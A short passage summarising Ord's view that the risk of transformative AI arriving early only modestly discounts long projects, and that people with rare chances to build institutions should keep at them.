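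By Ord's estimate, the risk that transformative AI arrives before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by a fifth, or even by half. That is a small loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. He doesn't think each person needs to hedge, provided that somebody is working on every plausible case. In his view, people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution should take it.
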